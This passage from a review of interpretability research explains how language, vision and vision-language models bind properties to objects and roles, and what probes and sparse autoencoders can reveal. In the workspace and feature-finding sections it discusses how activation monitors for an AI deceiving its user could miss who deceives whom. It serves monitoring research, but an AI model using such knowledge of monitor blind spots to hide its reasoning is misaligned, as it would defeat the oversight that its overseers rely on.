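Reflexive retrieval, in which the model seems to need the answer in order to find it, arises because attention in these models can't reach later tokens. If the text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?", the model processed "Tim" before "tea", so it couldn't have stored "tea" at Tim's position for the question to match. It can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to the position of "tea". The question then retrieves the pointer from that position, and the pointer leads back to "Tim".

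Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the copied vector contained the word "pie" or a pointer to it. They changed the other text so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't occur in the original. When they copied the vector at the same layer as before, the model didn't answer "cod", so the vector must have held a pointer with nothing to point to in the original. When they copied it one layer later, the model did answer "cod", because it had already looked up the word by that layer.

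The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 2 and 72 billion weights, on two tasks, and two of these models on eight further tasks. The pattern was similar throughout. With twenty groups, position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from a group close to the one that position indicated, so the models seem to have represented position only roughly. One might expect this crowding if tags lie in a continuous space.

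In the middle, one of the other two mechanisms takes over, depending on where the answer comes in its group. The model relies on reflexive retrieval if the answer comes first, as "Tim" does in "Tim loves tea", and mainly on lexical retrieval if it comes last.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula to predict how the model's probabilities would be spread over the twenty possible answers. For each group i, the score is

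Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

p, l and r are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval point to. N is a bell curve centred on p. Its width σ depends on p, so the curve can be broad in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 for the group named inside it and 0 for all others. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the behaviour of Gemma 2 2B, and the weights of the last two terms could also vary with the group.

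The formula scored 0.95 on average on a measure of how closely it matches the model's probabilities after an intervention, where 1 means identical probabilities. A version that put all the probability on the group at position p scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all twenty groups as equally likely. A version that kept all three terms but replaced the bell curve with a single spike scored 0.85. These scores do not measure how often the model answers correctly.

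These interventions create conflicts that ordinary texts don't contain. Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, and when the researchers made position agree with one of the others, the model gave the shared answer very reliably. So the weakness of position in the middle of a list doesn't mean that the model gets most questions about the middle wrong, but it does leave the model with less information to use if another mechanism weakens. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added up to 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, lexical retrieval weakened and positional information about the first half of the list nearly disappeared, except for the first group. They suggest that this may be why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

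### When training produces tags

Nobody designs tags into these models, so something about training must favour them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to identify it. Most of their experiments used sequences of arbitrary words in the pattern ABA or ABB. The network received one complete sequence and had to finish a second that followed the same pattern with new words.

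To test whether a network represented the roles A and B separately from the words, the researchers replaced its average vector for one role with its average vector for the other and counted how often the answer switched to the one the opposite pattern required. The answer switched 98 per cent of the time when any word could play either role in training, but almost never when every word always played the same role. Both kinds of network were nearly perfect on new sequences that resembled their training data, so accuracy on those sequences did not reveal the difference. With a small vocabulary, the network that had learned fixed roles failed when the researchers reversed the roles.

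Training pushes a network to represent words separately from their roles only if the same words appear in different roles in the data. This helps to explain why some networks can't handle "hedgehog" as a grammatical object if it appeared only as a subject in training. Li and Webb report that variety in the data also determined whether binding tags appeared in a task with entities and attributes. The design of the network mattered much less, and even networks without attention showed signs of tags.

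### The verbalizable workspace

Researchers found the tags above by looking for binding. Someone who wants to monitor what a model is thinking about would probably start with something easier to read, such as a list of active concepts. In 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a promising source for such a list, the *verbalizable workspace*. This is the small part of an activation vector that lies along directions that make the model more likely to say particular words. It accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the vectors, but swapping concepts within it strongly affects what the model says.

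Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace also contains the relations between its concepts. A monitor would need those relations, because "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" involve the same concepts. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT.

The researchers wrote 2,400 sentences with several grammatical constructions, in sets of four such as "The doctor treated the lawyer", "The lawyer treated the doctor" and the passive version of each. In this set, the doctor gives treatment in two sentences and receives it in two, and comes first once in each role, so word order alone can't reveal the role. The researchers then trained probes to decode the role from four sources: the whole activation vector, its workspace part (the 16 most active word directions), what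 remained after they removed that part, and a random part with the same number of dimensions.

| Role decoded from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Everything except the workspace | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random part of equal size | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Workspace | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The workspace scored slightly lower than a random part of the vector, and more flexible probes didn't change this. Removing the workspace also barely lowered the score. By this test, the workspace is close to a bag of concepts.

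The high scores for the whole vector need some caution because they come from probes that had already trained on the same pairs of people. When probes trained on doctors and nurses and on teachers and students were tested on drivers and passengers, those at the end of the sentence did worse than guessing, whichever source they read. At the word for the person, probes scored 0.59 to 0.64 on the whole vector and 0.51 to 0.52 on the workspace. On Qwen, they scored higher on a random part of the vector (0.71) than on the whole vector. A part can't contain more information than the whole, so differences of this size partly reflect how well a probe learns from three pairs of words. The workspace still did worst, but the study gives only weak evidence of a general direction for "the one who does it" anywhere in these models.

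Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by pushing activation vectors along a direction they had fitted to the model's answers about who did what. In the two Gemma models, this made the model more or less likely to name a given person as the doer, depending on the direction of the push. If the push had altered the binding, its effect should have depended on the person's role in the sentence. That dependence was no greater than when they pushed along a direction for someone the sentence didn't mention. In a separate check of their editing method, exchanging "doctor" for "nurse" in the workspace should have changed the model's answer, but it changed the relevant probability by less than 0.005 in all three models. The pushes may have been too weak, so this part of the study is poor evidence either way.

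In the last experiment, the researchers erased the ten most active word directions and compared the loss of accuracy on questions about roles with the loss on questions about which person fitted a professional description. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, erasing them at the person's word reduced accuracy on the role questions from 0.99 to 0.74, while accuracy on the description questions stayed at 0.92. Erasing a random part of the same size caused almost no damage specific to binding. Qwen showed no such effect. Gemma-3-12B lost accuracy on both kinds of question, so its result is unclear, although Dawlah and colleagues count it as no damage specific to binding.

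So a monitor that reads off the most active words would probably miss who is deceiving whom. The workspace may still play a part in binding, and the result for Gemma-3-27B-IT suggests that it does in some models. Binding tags may be hard to find there because the workspace consists of directions that promote particular words, and a tag that means roughly "belongs to the second pair" doesn't obviously promote any word.

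A monitor could look for tags directly. Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt developed *propositional probes*, which Dawlah and colleagues consider the closest earlier work to theirs. These probes first decode what each word stands for. They then compare the words' vectors in a part of the space where words that belong together have similar vectors, and combine the matching words into statements such as "Alice lives in France".

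### What a tag refers to

In the swapping experiments, a tag works as a marker that groups a name with a country. This description is incomplete, because two items can have matching markers without the text relating them, as with the apple that wasn't in Box E. The lookback experiments support a more specific description, in which a tag is a pointer that directs attention to a place in the text. The failed search for "cod" fits this description well, since a pointer doesn't work if nothing in the text matches it.

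A pointer can lead to a place in the text without referring to the person or thing described there, just as a library shelf mark leads to a biography of Napoleon without being about Napoleon. The pointer "second drink" leads to the word "coffee", and whether the model thereby represents some coffee depends on how it uses the word. To refer to Bob, a tag would have to work more like an object file and stay with him as the text adds new information about him.

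A few results suggest that tags could help a model tell individuals apart and recognize repeated mentions of the same one. Feng and Steinhardt tested texts in which two people shared a name, such as a Carol from Italy and a Carol from Japan with different hobbies. As before, swapping the tags on one side lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, and swapping them on both sides restored it to 1.00. Tags can therefore keep the two Carols apart, although the model could still distinguish them by country. Dai and colleagues tested texts that repeated a clause about one box before introducing others. The direction for order still separated the second box from the third when both appeared at the same place in the text and after the same number of clauses. The direction therefore seems to track the order of distinct boxes rather than of mentions, which requires the model to treat the repeated box as the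 same one.

But nothing happens to the people in these texts, so the experiments can't show whether Bob's tag would stay with him if he moved from Thailand to Peru or changed his name. Lexical and reflexive retrieval depend on particular words, and a text can stop using the word "Bob" while still talking about him. Retrieval by order of introduction is better suited to following him, because the second person introduced in a story remains the second whatever happens to him later. But order becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list.

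## How vision models bind properties to objects

Language models can use the order in which a text mentions things to keep them apart, but the objects in a photograph come in no order. Before 2025, several researchers doubted that image models kept objects apart. In *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) wrote that feedforward convolutional networks, which pass information through their layers without loops, stay tied to their input and "represent things as stuff". On this view, such a network is like Quine's child, who may recognise apple stuff but not single apples.

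Vision transformers also pass information through their layers only once, but attention lets them compare image patches. If a network recorded which patches belong to the same object, its later layers could collect each object's properties separately.

### Whether two patches belong to one object

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether vision transformers represent which patches belong to the same object. They trained a probe to predict this from the activation vectors of two patches, using photographs that come with an outline of every object. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always predicting "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time.

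| Vision transformer | What it learned to do in training | Accuracy of the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | treat altered views of one picture alike | 90.2% |
| Supervised | name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP | match pictures with captions | 82.9% |
| Masked autoencoder | fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

The probe made nearly two-thirds fewer errors on DINOv2-Large than always answering "different" would, and about one-seventh fewer on the masked autoencoder. All four models are vision transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the information the probe detects. Li and colleagues credit the training objective, and suggest that DINOv2 has to learn what stays the same across views of a picture, such as its objects. But the models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

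The researchers compared several kinds of probe. The simplest gives each patch a score of its own and adds the two scores:

score(x, y) = w·x + w·y + b

Here x and y are the two patch vectors, w is a direction that the probe learns and b is a constant. This probe did much worse than one that multiplies the two vectors together, and Li and colleagues took this as evidence about how the network encodes the information. But a probe of this form can't express "same" for any network. Suppose a photograph shows a bus and a car, and we pick two patches from each. Then

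score(bus 1, bus 2) + score(car 1, car 2) = score(bus 1, car 1) + score(bus 2, car 2)

because both sides add up the same four patch scores and the same constants. The probe should give high scores to both pairs on the left and low scores to both pairs on the right, which is impossible if the totals are equal. Even if the network put one perfect tag on every patch of the bus and another on every patch of the car, this probe would fail. At best, it could learn that some kinds of patch, such as sky, usually belong to something large. Its failure therefore reveals nothing about the network.

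The probe that worked best makes a comparison instead:

score(x, y) = (W₁x)·(W₂y) + b

The matrices W₁ and W₂ reduce each patch vector to a shorter list of numbers, and the probe takes the dot product of the two lists. If the lists were (1, 0) for patches of the bus and (0, 1) for patches of the car, the dot product would be 1 for two patches of the same object and 0 otherwise. Attention compares queries with keys in the same way, so the network could use this information. In the middle layers, patches attended more to patches that the probe assigned to the same object, but the correlations in the two examples given were only 0.16 and 0.20.

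Another of their probes sorted each patch into a class, such as car or building, and then checked whether the classes matched, a comparison the adding probe cannot make. The class probe still did worse than the direct comparison, which suggests that the network encodes more than each patch's class.

To test whether DINOv2 tells identical objects apart, Li and colleagues made a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, whether they came from a car or the boat. In the middle layers, it grouped the patches of each individual car. In the later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. The network therefore seemed to distinguish the identical cars only in its middle layers.

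Using a picture of four identical cars, researchers subtracted one car's patch vectors from the matching vectors of each of the others. The differences formed a separate cluster for each car, as if each had its own binding tag. But the cars were also in different places, so the apparent tags could simply reflect each car's position, which the researchers count as part of the binding information.

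They then tested what happens without this information. In layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they took the part of each patch vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the image's patches. The first two rows of the table give the percentage overlap between the correct regions and the regions a retrained classifier produced from the altered vectors. The last row gives the model's error on its own training task.

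| | No shuffling | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling regions by class | 44.1 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Outlining individual objects | 35.1 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| Training error | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

Shuffling harmed the outlines of individual objects more than it harmed the class labels, as we would expect if the shuffled part helps to separate individual objects. When the researchers instead replaced each patch's part with the average for its true object, the score for individual objects rose from 35.1 to 37.0. This is weaker evidence, because they used the correct outlines to calculate the averages.

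Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on these tasks. They also assume that the probe cleanly separates binding from everything else in the vector. If the shuffled part also contained information about colour or texture, shuffling it would hurt performance for reasons unrelated to binding.

### How much of the pairing fits in one vector

Information that two patches belong to the same object doesn't specify that the object is red and square. Huang and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, measured the pairing of properties directly. In their images of 18 coloured shapes, the property code leaves 32.9 bits undetermined. The table shows how many of these bits each probe recovered from DINOv2-Large, using either the vectors for all the patches or the single summary vector for the image.

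| Source | Probe | Bits recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| Summary vector | Quadratic | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| Summary vector | Deep network | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention | 31.0 | 94.1% |

The first row is relevant to whether a bound object has its own direction. A linear probe for red squares measures the summary vector along one direction and converts the result into a probability. If the network had a separate direction for red squares, as it would under the scheme with one feature for every combination, this probe should find it. Its failure is therefore evidence that the network has no such direction, unlike the failure of the linear probe for "same object", which was inevitable.

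The linear probe's figure of 0.8 per cent is probably a little too low. For both probes, Huang and colleagues subtracted the amount of information about the properties alone that a quadratic probe had found. Subtracting the amount that a linear probe found would leave about 3.1 bits, or 9 per cent, which is still far below the quadratic probe's 37.9 per cent.

A quadratic probe multiplies entries of the vector by one another before adding them up, which can recover a pairing that no single direction captures. In a made-up example, the vector has two entries, a tag for red and a tag for square, and each tag is either 1 or −1. The vector is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) if red and square belong to the same object, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) if they belong to different objects. No direction gives high measurements for the first two vectors and low ones for the last two, but the product of the entries is 1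 for the first two and −1 for the last two.

Huang and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe that had to use the same weights for red in red squares, red circles and every other red shape, and the same weights for squares of any colour. The restricted probe lost only 2.4 of the 12.5 bits, so most of what the quadratic probe recovers comes from combining a reusable measurement of colour with a reusable measurement of shape, not from anything specific to red squares. As with the tensor product fits to language models, this describes how a researcher can extract the pairing, but the network may not compute it that way.

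The attention probe did far better because it could search for each object separately. For every combination of colour and shape, it learned a query, used it to weight the patches, and examined the weighted average. If the object was in the image, the highest weight almost always fell on one of its patches. A patch that shows part of a red square can have directions for both red and square active, so it needs no separate direction for red squares. The two properties can be paired because they are in the same place. But Clark's theory of properties at places requires no more than this.

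Huang and colleagues point out that the model might not use the information their probes decode. Their method also needs a fixed list of separate properties, so it can't yet handle a colour that varies continuously. In further tests, they combined the summary vector with an average of the patch vectors. The combination retained a smaller share of the information when there were more colours and shapes. The share also fell when objects hid one another, from 58.7 per cent with a high camera to 45.0 per cent with a low one. On natural photographs, the models kept 40 to 47 per cent, but the researchers had to estimate how often the properties occur together.

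*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) reports the same contrast in another model, SigLIP. Each picture contained one target, such as a red circle, among 10 to 50 other shapes. The probe had to identify the target's colour and shape, then do so again after the researchers swapped properties between the target and another object. Both versions contained the same number of each colour and shape, as scenes A and B did.

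A probe on the summary vector got both versions right 3.2 per cent of the time, and a probe on the average of all patches 3.5 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for guessing. A probe that used attention to select patches scored 93.5 per cent, although it was not given the target's location. When the target was alone in the picture, every probe was at least 99.6 per cent accurate, so all of them could identify the colours and shapes themselves.

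Part of the explanation is that averaging dilutes the target's contribution. SigLIP divides each image into 729 patches. If changing the target affects only four of them, the average changes by only 4/729 as much as those four patches do, while all the other shapes still affect it. The probes on the two summaries also seemed to rely on the scene as a whole. The accuracy of the probe on the average rose by 28.4 percentage points when the number of other objects with the target's shape rose from one to three, and fell by 24.9 points when the number with the other possible target shape rose from one to three. The attention probe was almost unaffected.

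The effect was smaller in natural photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked about pairs of objects of the same kind but different colours, such as the upper and lower of two animals. With the summary vector, both answers were correct 3.8 per cent of the time, and using the question to select patches raised this to 17.0 per cent. Even a probe given the animal's exact location scored only 33.0 per cent. The researchers attribute much of this to imprecise labels and multicoloured animals.

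### Binding that fades with distance

Li's probe could reach 90 per cent without detecting objects as such, because two patches of the same object are usually close together. In the preprint *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, independent researcher Singal (2026) tested how much distance matters. He trained similar probes on DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, but with equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then examined the same-object pairs.

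Accuracy on these pairs fell from 97.5 per cent for objects that covered two to four patches to 61.6 per cent for objects that covered at least 64. The cause seems to be distance, not size. For objects of about the same size in DINOv3, the probe gave an average probability of 0.74 that two patches belonged together when they were less than three patches apart. At 15 to 22 patches, the average was between 0.52 and 0.58, so the probe was nearly undecided. Singal describes the decline with the formula

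P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance between the patches, λ sets how quickly binding fades and c is a floor that remains at any distance. On another collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43.

Singal acknowledges that some fading is to be expected, because neighbouring patches usually look alike. He considers the floor more important and links it to object class. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate two objects of the same class than two of different classes. The gap remained when he compared only pairs at similar distances or only objects of similar size. A simple measure of patch-vector similarity produced a gap of about 5 to 6 points, so general similarity accounts for less than half of the probe's gap.

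Singal's results suggest that the probe detects whether two patches are close together and of the same kind, more than whether they are parts of one object. It groups the front and rear of a long bus only weakly, and it is more likely to merge two buses than a bus and a tree. If the network gave each object its own tag, the probe should group any two patches of a bus, however far apart, and separate them from every patch of the bus parked behind it. The probe's accuracy of 90.2 per cent is therefore much weaker evidence that the network represents object identity than it first appears.

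The distance effect doesn't exclude some record of individual objects. A network could link each patch of the bus to its neighbours, and those to theirs, from one end to the other, without needing a strong direct link between front and rear. This method is most likely to fail when two buses overlap in the picture, because a chain of links between similar patches could run from one into the other.

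Singal found the fading with three kinds of probe, in two collections of photographs, and in CLIP as well as the DINO models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one setup. (One of his probes is called linear but multiplies the two vectors' matching entries, so unlike Li's linear probe it can express "same".) The size of the effect is less certain, because in DINOv3 the probability fell by 0.19 to 0.44 between near and far pairs, depending on the probe. He measured distance in a straight line, which can be misleading for a curved object such as a snake. He made no interventions, so the results don't show why binding fades or whether the network depends on it.

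### Position indices in vision-language models

In a *vision-language model*, a vision encoder turns an image into patch vectors, and a language model receives these vectors as extra positions alongside the text. Because the model can answer questions about the image, researchers can test which information it uses to pair a colour with a shape.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, showed Qwen2-VL-7B several coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and let the model complete the caption. At the last word of the caption, the vectors in layers 19 and 20 varied mainly with the undescribed object's location, while those in layers 23 to 27 varied mainly with its colour and shape. The model seemed to locate the object first and then retrieve its colour and shape. The researchers call the location vector a *position ID*, a binding tag that encodes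 a location in the image instead of an order of mention.

They then looked for the attention heads responsible. Each layer has several of these modules, which run in parallel. They gave the model a picture of two objects, A and B, and a caption that mentioned A and left B for the model to describe. They also ran the model on a second picture, in which A and B had swapped places, and copied the output of single heads from that run into the run on the first picture. If a head had computed the location of the object missing from the caption, its copied output would direct the model to A's location in the first picture, and the model would name A again. The heads that had this effect were mostly in layers 18 to 21. Another experiment kept the locations the same and changed the object at B's location. It identified heads in layers 21 to 27 that retrieve the object's properties.

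The most direct test resembles the tag swaps in language models. Assouel and colleagues showed a model pictures of four shapes in a two-by-two grid and asked it for the colour of one shape. They calculated the average difference between the attention keys of patches at two positions in the grid, then added it to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of the other. If the retrieval heads find objects by position, they should then find each object at the other's position. Changing the keys in layers 21 to 28 made the model give the other object's colour 93 to 99 per cent of the time. Changing them only in earlier layers had much less effect.

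Some of a vision-language model's information about an object's position is outside the image patches that show the object. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to read the order of three objects in a row from the patches that showed them. When they applied the probe to the empty background, it assigned the areas above and below each object the same position as the object, dividing the image into vertical strips.

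An intervention showed that vision models use information in the background to locate objects. The researchers showed a model a picture of three squares in a row and asked for the colour of a square beside the middle one. When they swapped the information about left and right in the patches that showed the two outer squares, the answer didn't reliably change. When they also swapped it in the strips of background, the model gave the colour of the square on the opposite side. Results were similar in the five models they tested. Looking for a square's position only in the patches that show it would therefore miss much of what determines the answer.

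Most of this information comes from the vision encoder, but the language model can supply some. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's vectors with ones from a picture of a single square of the same colour in the middle, and replaced the background with an empty one. The models then made many more mistakes, but still did better than guessing. Swapping only the squares' vectors in the middle layers of the language model now changed the answer. The language model had apparently rebuilt the order from the arrangement of the patches.

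### Heads that match a word to a place

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced how Qwen3-VL-8B uses a question to find the right part of an image. They gave the model a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They found 16 attention heads that match the word for a shape with the panel containing that shape, and called them *binding heads*.

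To test the binding heads, the researchers ran the model on two strips with different questions. For example, the first question might be about a heart in panel 5 and the second about a star in panel 2. They copied the binding heads' output at the word "heart" in the first run to the word "star" in the second. In 85.9 per cent of cases, the model then gave the letter in panel 5 of the second strip. Because that letter came from the second strip, the copied output must have carried the panel's position rather than its letter. Copying the output of 16 random heads from the same layers had this effect at most 0.1 per cent of the time.

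They also separated the request from the layout. When they copied only the queries of eight heads, the model usually gave the letter inside the heart in the second strip. When they supplied eight heads with the keys from the first strip, it usually chose the panel in the position where the first strip had its star. The binding therefore comes from comparing a query that means roughly "look for a star" with keys that mean roughly "there is a star here". Other heads carry the resulting pointer to the end of the prompt, and a group of 32 heads then uses it to read the letter.

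If several panels contain the requested shape, the model has to list all their letters and keep track of which it has listed. It could keep a count, a record of the panels it has used, or a marker of how far it has got. To distinguish these, Gandikota and colleagues took a run in which the model had already listed letters from panels 2 and 4, and copied the vector at the last comma into a run on another strip, which had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. The model should continue with panel 3, the third heart, if the vector holds a count of two, with panel 1 if it holds a record of panels 2 and 4, and with panel 6 if it holds a marker at panel 4. When they copied the vector at layer 20, the model went to panel 6 in 98.4 per cent of cases.

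The marker follows panels rather than letters. When the next panel with a heart contained the letter the model had just listed, the model wrote that letter again in 95.8 per cent of lists, so it treated the two hearts as separate even though they had the same letter inside. This is the best evidence among these studies that a vision-language model can keep duplicates apart, though it does so by their positions.

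Assouel and colleagues compare their position indices with Pylyshyn's visual indexes, which also pick out objects without describing them. But a visual index stays with an object as it moves, whereas these experiments used still pictures, where an index for an object and an index for its location would work equally well. To tell which kind the model uses, researchers would have to show it a video of two identical hearts swapping places and test whether the index follows one heart or stays at the original location.

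### Errors in crowded scenes

Vision-language models make mistakes that resemble people's illusory conjunctions. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by Campbell and colleagues in which a model described the objects in a picture less accurately when the picture contained more groups of objects with shared properties. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to describe one cell in a grid of simple patterns. It reported a triangle with an X inside, but the triangle and the X were in neighbouring cells. Such mistakes became much less common when they gave the model each cell as a separate picture.

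Position indices explain some of these errors. Assouel and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B on grids of objects with mostly different colours and shapes, and on grids where many objects shared them. In the grids with more sharing, the vectors encoded each object's position less clearly. They then replaced the layer 18 vector at the end of the prompt with the average vector from the same place in the grids with less sharing, and measured how often the model named the missing object correctly.

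| Grid | Few shared properties | Many shared properties | Many shared, with the vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 objects | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 16 objects | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so poorly encoded positions cause some of the errors but probably not all. The reason shared properties make positions less clear is unknown. The model may use the words in the caption to find the objects it has already described, and "red" helps little when four objects are red. These results come from one fairly small model, so the error rates don't apply to the largest current models.

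Cui and colleagues corrected models' mistakes in a similar way, using questions about whether one object in a natural photograph was to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. They strengthened the directions for position in every patch, without giving the model the objects' locations. This corrected 54.5 per cent of Qwen2-VL-2B's mistakes and 40.2 per cent of Gemma-3-4b's, compared with 13.1 and 9.6 per cent when they strengthened random directions. The strength could differ for each image, which inflates the results for both methods, but the improvement persisted when they chose the strength on one set of images and tested it on another.

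## What feature-finding methods can show about objects

Researchers knew which pairings they were looking for when they found binding tags and position indices. Someone monitoring a model in ordinary use usually doesn't, and may have only a list of active features from a sparse autoencoder.

Suppose the features labelled "user", "assistant", "lying" and "suspects" are all active while a chatbot prepares a reply, and all four labels are right. The network might be representing that the user suspects the assistant of lying, or that the assistant suspects the user. The same features could also be active if the user were lying about what the assistant suspects, or if the text denied that anyone suspected anything. Even if only the first two possibilities are considered, and they are equally likely, the list of active features leaves out 1 bit, as it did for scenes A and B.

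Knowing the position at which each feature was active would help, but it would not be enough. Attention copies information between positions, so the "lying" feature might be active at the word "assistant" because the assistant is the suspected liar, because the assistant made the accusation, or because the word "lying" came shortly before.

The researcher could also look for one feature that stands for the whole situation. Huang and colleagues' framework allows this, since the same thing can count as a property or an object depending on the sets one starts with. But with 100 kinds of people and 50 verbs, there are 100 × 99 × 50 = 495,000 statements in which one kind of person does something to another kind, and a dictionary is unlikely to have a feature for each. From the four features alone, the researcher can conclude that the conversation probably involves suspicion and lying, and so is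 worth reading, but can't tell who is under suspicion.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024, Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued against what he called the *strong feature hypothesis*, the idea that a complete list of a network's features would be a complete description of the network. If the hypothesis were true, a longer list would eventually settle whether the network represents objects. It assumes that everything the network represents has its own direction and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. Smith accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but doubted that they represent everything this way. He pointed out that proposals to make models safe by listing all their features and checking for dangerous ones depend on the strong hypothesis.

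One of his objections is that "a single meaning" is hard to define. *Dog* could be a simple concept or a combination of *greyhound*, *poodle* and so on. A bigger dictionary doesn't necessarily help. If a network has three directions for colours and three for shapes, the right number of features is six, but a large autoencoder could learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. At the extreme, it could learn a feature for every training example, which would explain nothing.

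Smith also argued that some directions might be used for internal bookkeeping, like the counter in a program's loop, and correspond to nothing in the input or output. And a system can have knowledge without a separate representation of it. AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, may prefer one move to another because it searched hundreds of positions, but it may not store the reasons anywhere. Smith follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in calling this kind of representation *tacit*.

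Readers mostly agreed with him, but one doubted that current methods could tell whether the hypothesis is false or is true of features that people can't understand. Smith suggested looking for a structure that has a clear function in a network but isn't a direction, and cited research on features that need more than one dimension. He added that people could always rescue the hypothesis by using "feature" more loosely. A reader partly defended the hypothesis. This reader expected directions wherever a network has to combine several pieces of information and make a decision about them in the same layer, because a flat decision boundary has exactly one direction at right angles to it. Smith thought this was a question for experiments. He later commented that he should have been more confident, at least about the claim that every feature has one meaning. If a network understands a concept by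 activating a feature for it, we still need to explain how the feature gets its meaning.

Binding doesn't refute the hypothesis by itself, because defenders of the hypothesis can count binding tags as features. A log that recorded both the concept and the tag at every position would let a researcher match them up. But a tag means something like "belongs to the second pair", which nobody can interpret without looking at what else has the same tag. So everything could still have a direction, but not every direction would have a meaning people can understand on its own.

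### Role-marked copies of features

A dictionary might also contain several features for one concept. Wattenberg and Viégas explain how this could happen if a network uses role matrices, which transform a vector according to the role it fills. In the simplest case, the network represents a pair as

z = x + Ay

Here x could be the one who suspects, y the one under suspicion, and A a matrix that rotates y. If v is the direction for "user", then a user who suspects someone appears as v and a user under suspicion as Av. If the rotation is random, v and Av are nearly perpendicular, so a sparse autoencoder trained on many such vectors would probably find 2m directions for m concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas call the extra directions *echo* features. With three roles, each concept would have three directions.

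Echo features could help the researcher because they include the role. If the list contained "user who suspects" and "assistant under suspicion", it would include the missing bit. But a labeller who reads only the passages that activate each feature would see users in both sets and might well label both features "user". The researcher might then discard one as a duplicate.

Copies would also make features less reliable for changing a model's behaviour, because the direction that best predicts a behaviour can differ from the one that best controls it. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous word to the vector for the current one, again after a rotation. A toxic current word then appears as v, and a toxic previous word as Av. If a researcher trains a probe only on harmless words that follow toxic ones, the probe will find Av. Subtracting Av everywhere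 would remove the record of the previous word's toxicity but leave the current word's, which may matter more for what the model writes next.

If the network used something like tensor products, 1,000 concepts could produce a million directions, one for every ordered pair. Many pairs would be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", which might be too rare even if each concept is common enough on its own. They also warn that tags might be practically random from one text to the next, as long as the tags within a text were far enough apart. An autoencoder would then have no stable direction to find.

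Wattenberg and Viégas describe all this as conjecture, and later work supports only parts of it. The 192 directions that probes found in the Othello network are in effect the same three states repeated for each of 64 squares, and a tensor product organised them well. But researchers chose those squares and states in advance, whereas an autoencoder has to discover its features. An autoencoder did find features for people's names that differed between givers and recipients, which is closer to what Wattenberg and Viégas predicted. Tags seem less random than they feared, since Dai and colleagues found one direction that ordered boxes in many different texts.

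*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) considers a similar duplication in models that process both images and text. It allows each concept to have one direction for images and another for captions. These copies differ by input type, not by role, so they wouldn't help determine who suspects whom.

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest testing this more directly by looking for one linear transformation that maps many features onto their apparent duplicates. Finding one would be good evidence that the duplicates are the same concepts in another role.

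### Why sparsity favours combinations

Autoencoders can also make the opposite mistake and merge concepts that the network keeps separate. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for "red triangle" that replaces separate features for "red" and "triangle", a problem known as *feature composition*. Grindrod traces it to the pressure for sparsity, since one active feature is sparser than two.

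A simple example shows the size of this incentive. Suppose red and triangle are directions of length 1 at right angles, and an activation vector is their sum. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single feature of length 1 that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the vector equally well at strength √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is lower.

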